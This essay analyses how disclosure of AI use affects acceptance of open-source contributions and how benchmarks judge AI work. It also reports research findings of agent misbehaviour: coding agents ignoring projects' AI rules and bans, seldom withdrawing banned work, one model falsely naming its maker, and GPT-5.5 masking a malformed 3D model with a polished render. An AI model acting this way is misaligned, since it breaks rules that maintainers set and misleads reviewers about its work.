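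A reasonable argument for judging code apart from its author is that people who use matplotlib benefit from faster code whoever wrote it, and that a reviewer who considers only the code has less opportunity to act on prejudice. This argument is strongest for something like a fix for a serious crash, where nearly all the value is in the code, and much weaker for a good first issue, which is partly meant for teaching.

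The blogger at jmason.ie (2026) raises the more basic objection that open-source projects have no obligation to accept anyone's contribution. That is a good answer to the claim that Shambaugh wronged the agent, but it does not show that reserving work for people is always wise, since reserving urgent repairs would delay them and harm users.

The case is poor evidence of how reviewers judge AI code, because Shambaugh's reason for closing the pull request had nothing to do with the quality of the patch. But it does show that disclosure can hurt a contribution's chances of acceptance. If the agent had passed itself off as a human beginner, the maintainers might have reviewed its patch normally. The concern about responsibility was also realistic. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator came forward only later and anonymously, and described the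 project as a social experiment.

### How much AI use contributors disclose

Open disclosure used to be very rare. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes a search of more than 250,000 repositories that found only 1,292 explicit mentions of using AI to create content, all in 156 repositories.

Disclosure has since become much more common in the software that other programs depend on most. In the GitHub repositories behind the most widely used packages, 0.48% of commits carried an explicit AI mark in August 2025 and 5.32% did in July 2026. A commit counted if its author was a known AI agent or if its message credited an AI tool in a recognised format. Measured in other ways or in other places, the share is quite different:

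| Where and when | What is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used packages, July 2026 | Commits with an AI mark | 5.32% |
| Widely used packages, July 2026 | Active repositories with at least one marked commit | 15.4% |
| Widely used packages, January to June 2026 | Commits with an AI mark | 4.13% |
| Fifteen large projects, January to June 2026 | Commits with an AI mark | 1.05% |
| Pull requests flagged as AI slop, July 2024 to July 2026 | Pull requests that disclosed AI use from the start | 13.9% |

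Over the year to July 2026, a hundred repositories accounted for 85% of the marked commits, while most active repositories had none. The fifteen large projects have a low rate partly because the selection favored projects written in C.

These counts also miss many disclosures. Policies that specify where to disclose AI use usually name the pull request description, which accounts for 68 of the 105 locations that Hora and colleagues recorded. A scan of commits does not cover those descriptions, so a contributor could follow the project's rule and still appear to have disclosed nothing.

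Estimates of actual AI use are far higher. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, and 51% used them daily. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that adoption of coding agents on GitHub was close to 30% in early 2026, and 76% in new projects.

The difference between 51% and 5% doesn't measure concealment, because the survey counts people, who may use AI every day to ask questions and still write most of their commits themselves. The survey also covers developers working on private software. The 76% figure is for new projects, whereas the most widely used packages tend to be older and may have more cautious maintainers.

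The share of commits with a mark depends on two unknowns:

marked share = share of commits made with AI × share of those that carry a mark

The number of marked commits sets a rough minimum for AI use in these packages, but it doesn't show how many people hide their use. The July 2026 count is consistent with AI helping on half of all commits and about one in nine of those being marked, or with AI helping on a tenth and about half of those being marked.

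The pull requests flagged as slop avoid part of this problem, because a maintainer believed that AI had produced each one. Some disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. But maintainers can be wrong about who wrote the code, and they had less reason to flag good work by people who disclosed their AI use. The disclosure rate among all contributors who use AI could therefore be considerably higher than in this sample.

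### Why contributors disclose

Much of the recent rise in disclosure comes from Claude Code, which adds a co-author line to commits by default. In the widely used packages, commits with this line rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. Over the same months, co-author lines for Cursor rose from 1 to 48 and those for Copilot from 1 to 2. If developers had generally become more willing to disclose AI use, we would expect larger rises for Cursor and Copilot too. More likely, more people were using Claude Code and left its default setting on.

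Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, sees disclosure as a social strategy for developers who want credit for being open but worry about how others will judge them. In the 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 that Kraishan analysed, many messages mentioned an AI tool without saying that it had written any of the code, and only 29.5% credited the AI explicitly. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot.

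Some developers probably choose vague wording to protect their reputations, but these figures are weak evidence of it. We would expect the same difference between Claude and Copilot if Claude often writes the credit itself and Copilot usually leaves it to the developer. Kraishan also found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, so the sample omits developers who never mentioned AI, including everyone who successfully hid using it. The 29.5% is therefore not the share of all AI-assisted commits that disclose AI use.

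The reactions Kraishan measured were mild. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, and the comments stayed neutral in tone. The developer's choice of tool predicted the reaction far better than explicit credit did. Contributors may still not disclose their AI use if they expect worse reactions, as the office workers in Reif and colleagues' first experiment did.

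A project's rules can make disclosing AI use safer or riskier. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promise not to penalise AI use, but they reject pull requests that they suspect of undisclosed AI use. This gives AI users a good reason to disclose. The maintainers of Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, encourage disclosure and say they don't use it to police which tools people choose.

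A ban has the opposite effect, because admitting AI use guarantees rejection. Contributors who know about the ban can write the code themselves, go elsewhere or hide their AI use. The few who disclose will mostly be people who haven't read the rules, or agents whose tools disclose AI use automatically. Such a project will therefore reject almost all disclosed AI work, whatever its quality.

Some projects allow AI-assisted work but regard it as second best. In a July 2026 debate on a mailing list for the Haskell programming language, Angermann (2026) asked whether another participant would object to AI-assisted work even if the contributor disclosed it, understood it and met the project's standards. If so, Angermann argued, disclosure no longer only records where the code came from but also marks it as work that the project does not fully accept. The other participant had already replied that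 the dispute was about whether such work is acceptable.

Angermann's objection is good where reviewers dislike work just because AI produced it, since contributors would then be disclosing information that counts against them. It is weaker where reviewers use the disclosure to decide what to check, as they might with code from an unfamiliar library. Contributors often can't tell which kind of reviewer they will get.

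Some disclosures must also come from honesty, since people disclose even when nothing requires it. Repository records can't show how many, because a co-author line looks the same whether the developer felt obliged to add it, followed a rule or never noticed that the tool added it. The clearest evidence would come from contributors who disclose AI use when their tool adds no mark and no one on the project asks.

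### What changes after a project adopts a policy

A disclosure rule can only work if whoever prepares the pull request knows about it, and coding agents rarely look for such rules. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real issues from 49 projects with rules about AI. The agents worked on isolated copies of the projects and had to write the code and a pull request description. They opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs.

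Where the project required disclosure, the agents disclosed AI use truthfully in 17% to 40% of runs. When the researchers copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, the instruction file that agents load automatically, three of the four agents improved to between 60% and 77%. The fourth, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stayed at about 20%. The researchers changed only the instructions, so this is good evidence that a rule's placement can affect how often agents follow it, though newer models may need less help following it.

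Some contributors fail to disclose AI use without meaning to hide it, because they let an agent describe their contribution and the agent has not read the disclosure rule. Some disclosures are also false. GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company as its maker, even after Yang and colleagues had told it to add the missing disclosure.

Bans worked much less well. No agent declined on its own to contribute to a project that forbids AI work. When the researchers told the agents which rule they had broken and asked them to fix the submission, even the most compliant agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, withdrew its work in only 7 of 30 runs. Projects that ban AI can expect to keep receiving agent-written pull requests unless the people running the agents intervene.

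Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich provide the main evidence on whole projects. As Rahman and colleagues summarize it, projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure, richer discussion during review, and differences in code quality. The policies may well have caused some of this, but maintainers have most reason to write one when AI contributions are increasing, and disclosure was rising anyway as more people used tools that mark their own output. Richer discussion could mean that reviewers were helping contributors more or that they had more objections.

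Many projects wrote their policies after the merge rate for strangers' pull requests had already fallen. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 popular projects and used trends from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 without the surge in AI use. One-time contributors submitted 5.8% more pull requests than forecast, and their merge rate was 18.18% lower in relative terms, a fall from about 50% to about 40% based on the reported figures.

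The size of that fall is uncertain. Afroz and colleagues estimate that the merge rate was 3.45% below forecast for repeat contributors but only 1.06% below for all contributors. The overall fall would normally be smaller than the fall in either group only if the mix had shifted towards the more successful group, but the mix hardly changed. The researchers forecast each series separately, so at least one forecast is probably off. When they tested their method by pretending that the surge had begun in 2024, they correctly found no effect on pull requests overall, but they don't report that test for one-time contributors.

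The study also did not identify which pull requests involved AI. Weaker submissions could explain the fall, but so could overworked maintainers or growing suspicion of strangers, which would also hurt newcomers who wrote all their own code. New written policies are a less likely cause, since nearly all the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026.

The rules maintainers prefer could make contributing harder for newcomers. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 63% said their projects were likely to require disclosure, while 67% said their projects were likely to make contributors show that they understood their work. Some projects already set stricter rules for new contributors. The maintainers of mypy, a tool for checking Python code, close newcomers' pull requests that are mostly AI-generated with little human input, and Hugging Face's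 Transformers library does not allow AI-generated code in a first contribution. In such projects, a newcomer who discloses AI use may lose the chance of a review that a regular contributor might still get.

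## Acceptance rates as measures of AI capability

The acceptance rate of AI work shows how often projects accept it, but it is also affected by things other than what AI can do. It combines the quality of the work with the effect of the AI label, the projects' rules and the choice of which work goes to which reviewers. For example, if a project closes newcomers' AI-written patches unread, each one lowers the rate as much as a patch that breaks the software.

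### How different causes produce the same rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI agents submit 100 patches, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a fault serious enough to justify rejection. Reviewers who don't know where the patches came from accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. When the same patches are labelled as AI work, reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. In the last row, a fifth of the projects also close labelled patches without reading them, and every project gets a similar mix of patches.

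| | Sound patches accepted (of 60) | Unsound patches accepted (of 40) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 54 | 8 | 62% |
| AI label | 48 | 4 | 52% |
| AI label, a fifth of projects close it unread | 38.4 | 3.2 | 41.6% |

In every row, 60% of the agents' work was sound, but someone who saw only the 41.6% might conclude that most of it was faulty.

In general form, the calculation is

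acceptance rate = (1 − *c*) × [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

where *q* is the share of submissions that are sound, *a* and *b* are the shares of sound and unsound work that reviewers accept, and *c* is the share closed unread. Selection has no symbol of its own because it can change all four. Easier tasks raise *q*, and a different set of projects can change *a*, *b* and *c*.

An analyst who sees the 52% and wrongly assumes that reviewers ignored the label would solve 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.52 and conclude that only about 46% of the work was sound. Agents whose labeled work is 60% sound therefore get the same acceptance rate as agents whose unlabeled work is about 46% sound. More pull requests would make the 52% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

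Outside information can rule out some explanations. If the analyst knew that 60% of the patches were sound, reviewers who still accepted 90% of those would accept at least 54% of all patches, even if they rejected every faulty one. A rate of 52% would mean that they had also become less willing to accept sound patches. But an analyst who already knew the share of sound patches would hardly need the acceptance rate to measure capability.

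### When the rate is too high

An acceptance rate can also make agents look better than they are. Suppose that half of the patches in the example never reach an outside reviewer, and the developers who asked for them merge 95% of that half themselves. If the other half are accepted at the rate in the last row, the overall rate is about 68%, higher than when every patch had an unbiased outside reviewer. Self-merging is common enough in repository records for this to matter.

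Easy tasks have a similar effect. If developers give agents only simple jobs and 80% of the patches are sound, reviewers who penalise the label will accept 66%, more than the 62% they would accept from the original, harder mix if it were unlabelled. Friendly projects can also hide a penalty. Maintainers who accept 95% of sound work and 40% of unsound work would accept 73% of the original patches, but many of the merged patches would be faulty.

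These errors don't reliably cancel out, and their balance can change from year to year. Suppose the agents improve until 70% of their labelled patches are sound, while a fifth of projects start closing such patches unread. The acceptance rate then falls from 52% to about 47%, which would make it look as if the agents had got worse.

Scores on the coding benchmark FrontierCode changed between versions while the models stayed the same. The benchmark estimates whether a patch is good enough to merge, and it comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 2.0 has more requirements that a patch must meet to score at all, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. The gap between the two models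 grew from 10 points to 28, so a new standard can also change how far apart models appear.

Cognition gave the harder test a new version number, so readers can tell that lower scores on it don't mean the models got worse. Maintainers usually don't announce when they become stricter or more lenient, so a change in acceptance rates can be mistaken for a change in the models' capability.

### METR's blinded review

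The main attempt to measure acceptance without the label comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI and 47 by people. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades patches by running tests. METR wanted to know how many of the patches that pass those tests would be merged by a maintainer.

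The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub without being told its source. They either accepted it or requested changes and explained why. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

The projects had originally merged all the human patches, so a perfectly consistent process would have accepted them all. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

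The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. That is about 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections, without asking maintainers to review all of them. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. Maintainers also reviewed patches from different models for the same issue, but METR found no sign that seeing an issue several times made them harsher or more lenient.

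The blinding was imperfect. METR acknowledges that AI code's typical mistakes and stylistic habits could have revealed its source, and that maintainers might have recognised human patches already in their projects. The maintainers also knew that some patches came from people. METR does not report asking them to guess the source of each patch, which would have shown how well the blinding worked.

Even so, recognition probably explains little of the result. The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so they either did not recognise many of them or did not base their decisions on recognising them. If they had identified every AI patch, a penalty of three or four points, which is about what the Microsoft label experiment could not rule out, would still explain only a small part of the 28-point difference.

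That difference is not a clean comparison of AI with people, however, because the human contributors had usually been able to revise their patches in response to feedback before the projects merged them, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore cautions against comparing the two directly, and does not treat the results as a limit on what the models could do with better instructions or feedback. Other choices favoured the AI patches, as METR removed leftover debugging files from them and told maintainers to ignore missing tests.

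The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Estimates of capability depend heavily on the choice of grader. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. METR considers the exact horizons unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks take a similar amount of time. All of these models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the results are more useful for deciding how to measure acceptance than for judging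 what current agents can do.

### Whether other measures blind their judges

Several prominent measures of AI capability are also based on whether a maintainer or client would accept the work, or whether an expert would prefer it, but they differ in what the judges know.

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked work by people and by AI without labels showing which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations, and each was based on real work by an experienced professional. Experts in the same occupation judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the human version.

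The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they admit that experts may have recognised some of the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting the work to hide these clues would have changed what the experts were judging, since style and formatting were part of its quality.

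OpenAI has since developed an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than the previous Astra model, but does not explain how OpenAI graded the work.

Blinding is easier when the judge is a program. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval tasks and had an AI model compare the human and AI versions, masking who had produced each version and balancing the order in which the judge saw them. Three AI judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of pairs, but this agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference for a certain style.

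Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index almost certainly know which work is the AI's, because their training covers common failures of AI work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and floor plans, that professionals had already completed. Evaluators compare the AI's work, called the "alternative", with the professional's, called the "reference", and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes the same procedure.

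To guard against unfairness, the researchers told evaluators not to penalise AI work for minor flaws that the professional's version also had, and decided each case by a majority of three evaluators, who agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement does not rule out bias, because evaluators who share a prejudice will also agree.

They re-examined every verdict in the AI's favour for mistakes, but checked only a sample of 50 projects for cases where evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. They found none in the sample, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate at the time (2.5%). If evaluators had wrongly failed that agent on 5.8% of projects, its true success rate would have been about 8%.

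Errors that frequent are unlikely, because most of the early failures were obvious. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of cases and corrupted files in 17.6%, and a client would also reject either from a person. Knowing the source could matter more as the work approaches professional quality, and the best agent's rate had risen to about 16% by July 2026.

The index also has no human baseline like METR's. It uses the professional's version as the standard of success, so that version cannot fail. If evaluators judged a second freelancer's work on the same project the way they judge the AI's, they would probably reject some of it, but nobody knows how much. Mixing such work in with the AI's would provide a baseline, and it would also blind evaluators to authorship if they were not told which was which.

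FrontierCode grades patches automatically, so there is no human judge to blind. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the grading criteria in advance. Programs then run tests and check that the patch changes only what it should, while a language model assesses the code's quality. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for meeting further criteria. The 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore an average score, not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge.

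An AI label cannot affect individual verdicts in this system, but the maintainers wrote their criteria for a test of AI models and may have demanded more than they would of a colleague. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed because it printed the first line of a warning message with one command and the later lines with another. The program behaved the same, but the code could cause trouble if someone later changed where warnings go. Some maintainers would block a person's patch over this, while others would fix it themselves or let it pass.

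Cognition also reports that the benchmark's reference solution differs from the code the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0. Some of those changes fixed subtle faults in the original code. But they suggest that the benchmark's standard is often higher than the one the projects applied to human contributors, so its scores may understate how often maintainers would accept the work.

### Comparing the remedies

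No single change to a study's design separates all the causes of a low or high acceptance rate.

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Removes most of the label effect | Reviewers may recognise AI style | Willing reviewers and, usually, paid time |
| Random disclosure | Measures the label effect | The quality of the work | A very large number of submissions |
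| Human baseline | Shows how strict and consistent reviewers are | Any penalty for the label | Human work on the same tasks |
| Comparison within projects | Removes fixed differences between projects | Different tasks and contributors | Much of the data |
| Policy changes | Show how a rule affects real decisions | Other changes at the same time | Enough similar projects to compare |
| Reporting a range | Shows how far the result depends on assumptions | Which assumption is right | A less simple headline |

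Blinding takes little extra effort when researchers already have people judging the work, but the expert judging takes a lot of time. GDPval collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks per model, and each comparison took over an hour. If experts judged one pair at a time, that would come to about 2,000 hours per model.

Researchers can replace the experts with AI judges, but a blinded judge still has to be competent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the Remote Labor Index team tried this, the AI judge ranked the models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. Errors that large could easily exceed any bias that replacing the human judges would remove.

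Random disclosure has the opposite strength. In the invented example, researchers who randomly labelled half of the patches would find acceptance rates of 62% and 52% and could attribute the ten-point difference to the label. They still would not know that 60% of the patches were sound. To find that out, they could add some patches whose quality they already knew, as Singh and colleagues did in their label experiment. If reviewers accepted 80% of the labelled patches known to be sound and 10% of those known to be faulty, the researchers could work backwards from the 52%:

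*q* = (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60

This test works only if the known patches resemble the rest. Reviewers may catch planted faults more easily than the subtle ones that agents introduce. Submitting faulty patches to real projects would also repeat the University of Minnesota's mistake, so the test should use a simulated project.

A human baseline makes an acceptance rate easier to interpret, but dividing the AI rate by it, as METR did, does not give the share of AI work that is sound. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of sound patches, all the human patches are sound, and reviewers accept 34% of the AI patches. The adjusted score is then 34/68, or 50%. Half of the AI patches are sound if reviewers never accept faulty ones, but only about 29% are sound if reviewers accept 20% of faulty ones. The adjusted score still shows how AI patches fare compared with human ones, and METR uses it only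 for that comparison.

When an experiment is impossible, comparing pull requests within the same project removes many misleading differences between projects but discards much of the data. Yu and colleagues could use little more than a third of their pull requests this way, and three projects supplied 69% of the remaining Codex pull requests, so the results may depend heavily on how a few teams work. The method also excludes projects that never used agents. Yu and colleagues conclude that establishing cause and effect would require a randomised experiment.

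Policy changes can sometimes substitute for such an experiment. Researchers could compare acceptance rates before and after a project starts requiring disclosure, and use similar projects without the rule to account for wider trends. But projects don't adopt rules at random, and contributors may change what they submit afterwards. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared merge rates this way in 233 projects that had begun using a second agent. The rates fell by about 12 points, but the researchers could not tell whether the second agent had disrupted the work or submitted worse patches.

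A change in a tool's default settings would make a better test, because it changes the label on a particular date without changing the code. One promising case is the faulty version of Visual Studio Code that added a Copilot co-author line to commits made without Copilot. Researchers could compare how often outside reviewers accepted its users' work before, during and after the error. The comparison would probably understate the label's effect, because some reviewers would have overlooked the line and some contributors would have used other AI tools.

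When some results are missing, reporting the range of possible success rates takes almost no work. The Remote Labor Index could assess Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. It succeeded on 16.1% of those, and The Decoder notes that the rate would be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. If it had succeeded on all 22, the rate would be about 24%, so the missing projects could raise the reported rate by more than they could lower it.

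Studies should also report merge rates in more than one way, because researchers disagree about which pull requests to count. When Yu and colleagues excluded pull requests that were still open, the gap between co-authored work and the rest shrank from 26 points to 21.5. A study of agents could report one rate that counts unanswered requests and those closed under a rule as failures, another that leaves them out, and a third that also excludes self-merged work. If these rates differ widely, reporting only one would be misleading.

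### When the label belongs in the measure

Removing the label is a mistake when the aim is to predict how often AI work will be accepted in practice. A company that plans to have its agent openly submit patches to the projects in the invented example should expect 41.6% of its patches to be merged. The 62% rate applies only if nobody knows or minds that AI wrote the patches. Forecasts of how quickly AI will take over paid work also need acceptance rates for work disclosed as AI-written, since a client's refusal to use AI slows automation even when the work is good.

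The separate causes still matter to that company because they call for different responses. If its agent improved so that 80% of its patches were sound, its acceptance rate would rise from 41.6% to about 53%. If the agent stayed the same but every project agreed to read its patches, the rate would rise to 52%. The company could not learn from the practical rate alone that persuading maintainers to read its patches could help almost as much as greatly improving the agent.

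Labeling work as AI-produced can also help measure its quality, because the label can help a judge find faults. One Remote Labor Index project required a 3D model of a building and a realistic picture of it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator trained to expect such tricks would open the model and check, but one who assumed that a professional had made both might not. Blinding could therefore give the AI credit for work it had not done.

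Blinding can also hide whether anyone will maintain a patch, which many reviewers care about. This is a good reason to include the AI label when measuring the value of the whole contribution, but a weaker one when measuring whether the agent can write the code, because a company could assign an employee to maintain the code.

A measure of practical acceptance has to show reviewers the authorship label they would see in practice, and those reviewers have to decide as real ones would. Trained evaluators who imagine a reasonable client may be more or less tolerant than paying clients. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more of the code, so even blinded acceptance rates for the same agent may not be comparable from one year to the next. Researchers could check for such a shift by having reviewers judge some of the same old patches each year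 and comparing the acceptance rates.
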